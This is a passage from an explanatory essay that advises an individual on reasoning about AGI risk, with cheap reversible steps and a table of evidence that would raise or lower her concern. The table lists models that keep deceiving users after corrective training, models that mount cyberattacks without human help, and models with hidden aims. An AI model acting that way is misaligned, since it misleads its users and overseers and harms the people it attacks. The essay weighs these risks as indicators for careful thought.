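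Robust measures also take time, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many won't be ready if AGI arrives within a few years. That is a reason to begin with the quickest ones. Reporting rules and whistleblower protection should probably come early, because they need legislation but no new research facilities.

### What one person can do

The programme and the halt are things a whole society does, and the 40-year-old can barely change her own risk by herself. She can still take several steps that cost little and that she could easily reverse:

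- Spend a few evenings reading, then write down her probability that AGI arrives in her lifetime and her probability of catastrophe if it does. She can look at both again once a year.
- Ask political candidates what they think about testing, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- Give some money or professional help to a group whose results outsiders can check.
- Learn to use AI in her own work, and keep a few months' expenses in savings. Neither makes a catastrophe less likely, but both would help if AGI took her job, and savings are useful if anything else does.

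For anything larger, she can ask whether she could undo it within a year or two and whether she would still be content with it if AGI arrived in 2090. An evening course in AI policy passes both tests, while cashing in her pension fails both. A move into safety research could pass if she has the right skills and could return to her old profession. She would then have a much better chance of making a difference than most people.

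### What should change her mind

The observations below would bear on different parts of the calculation. Several come from the indicators that Sarma and colleagues suggest governments monitor.

| What the estimate depends on | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| When AGI arrives | AI does most AI research, or does well on reasoning problems unlike anything in its training | Abilities level off for several years while spending on training keeps growing |
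| How dangerous it would be | Models keep deceiving their users after training meant to stop it, or carry out complex cyberattacks without human help | A method reliably exposes a model's hidden aims, including aims that outside testers planted |
| How much precautions help | Companies abandon safety commitments when a rival moves ahead | Rival countries agree on limits and can verify them |

Some news fits none of these categories. A company's share price or a single impressive demonstration is weak evidence about whether AGI would be safe. Even a large fall in AI investment would mainly affect when AGI arrives.

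Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such observations as automatic triggers. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People argue about what a result means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Writing down in advance how far each observation would move her estimate is still worthwhile, because a surprise is easy to explain away afterwards.

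She is probably worrying too little if she demands proof of danger before supporting a measure that would hardly burden her, or if she decides after each new AI achievement that the task never required intelligence. Relying on estimates from people with a schedule to keep is another bad sign. Price recounts that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

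She is probably worrying too much if she supports every proposed restriction because extinction would be so bad, without asking how much each one would reduce the risk. The same is true if she raises her estimate after every alarming headline but never lowers it, or treats a model's good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Losing sleep for months without taking any of the easy steps on the list is also a sign, because the worry is then harming her without making anyone safer.
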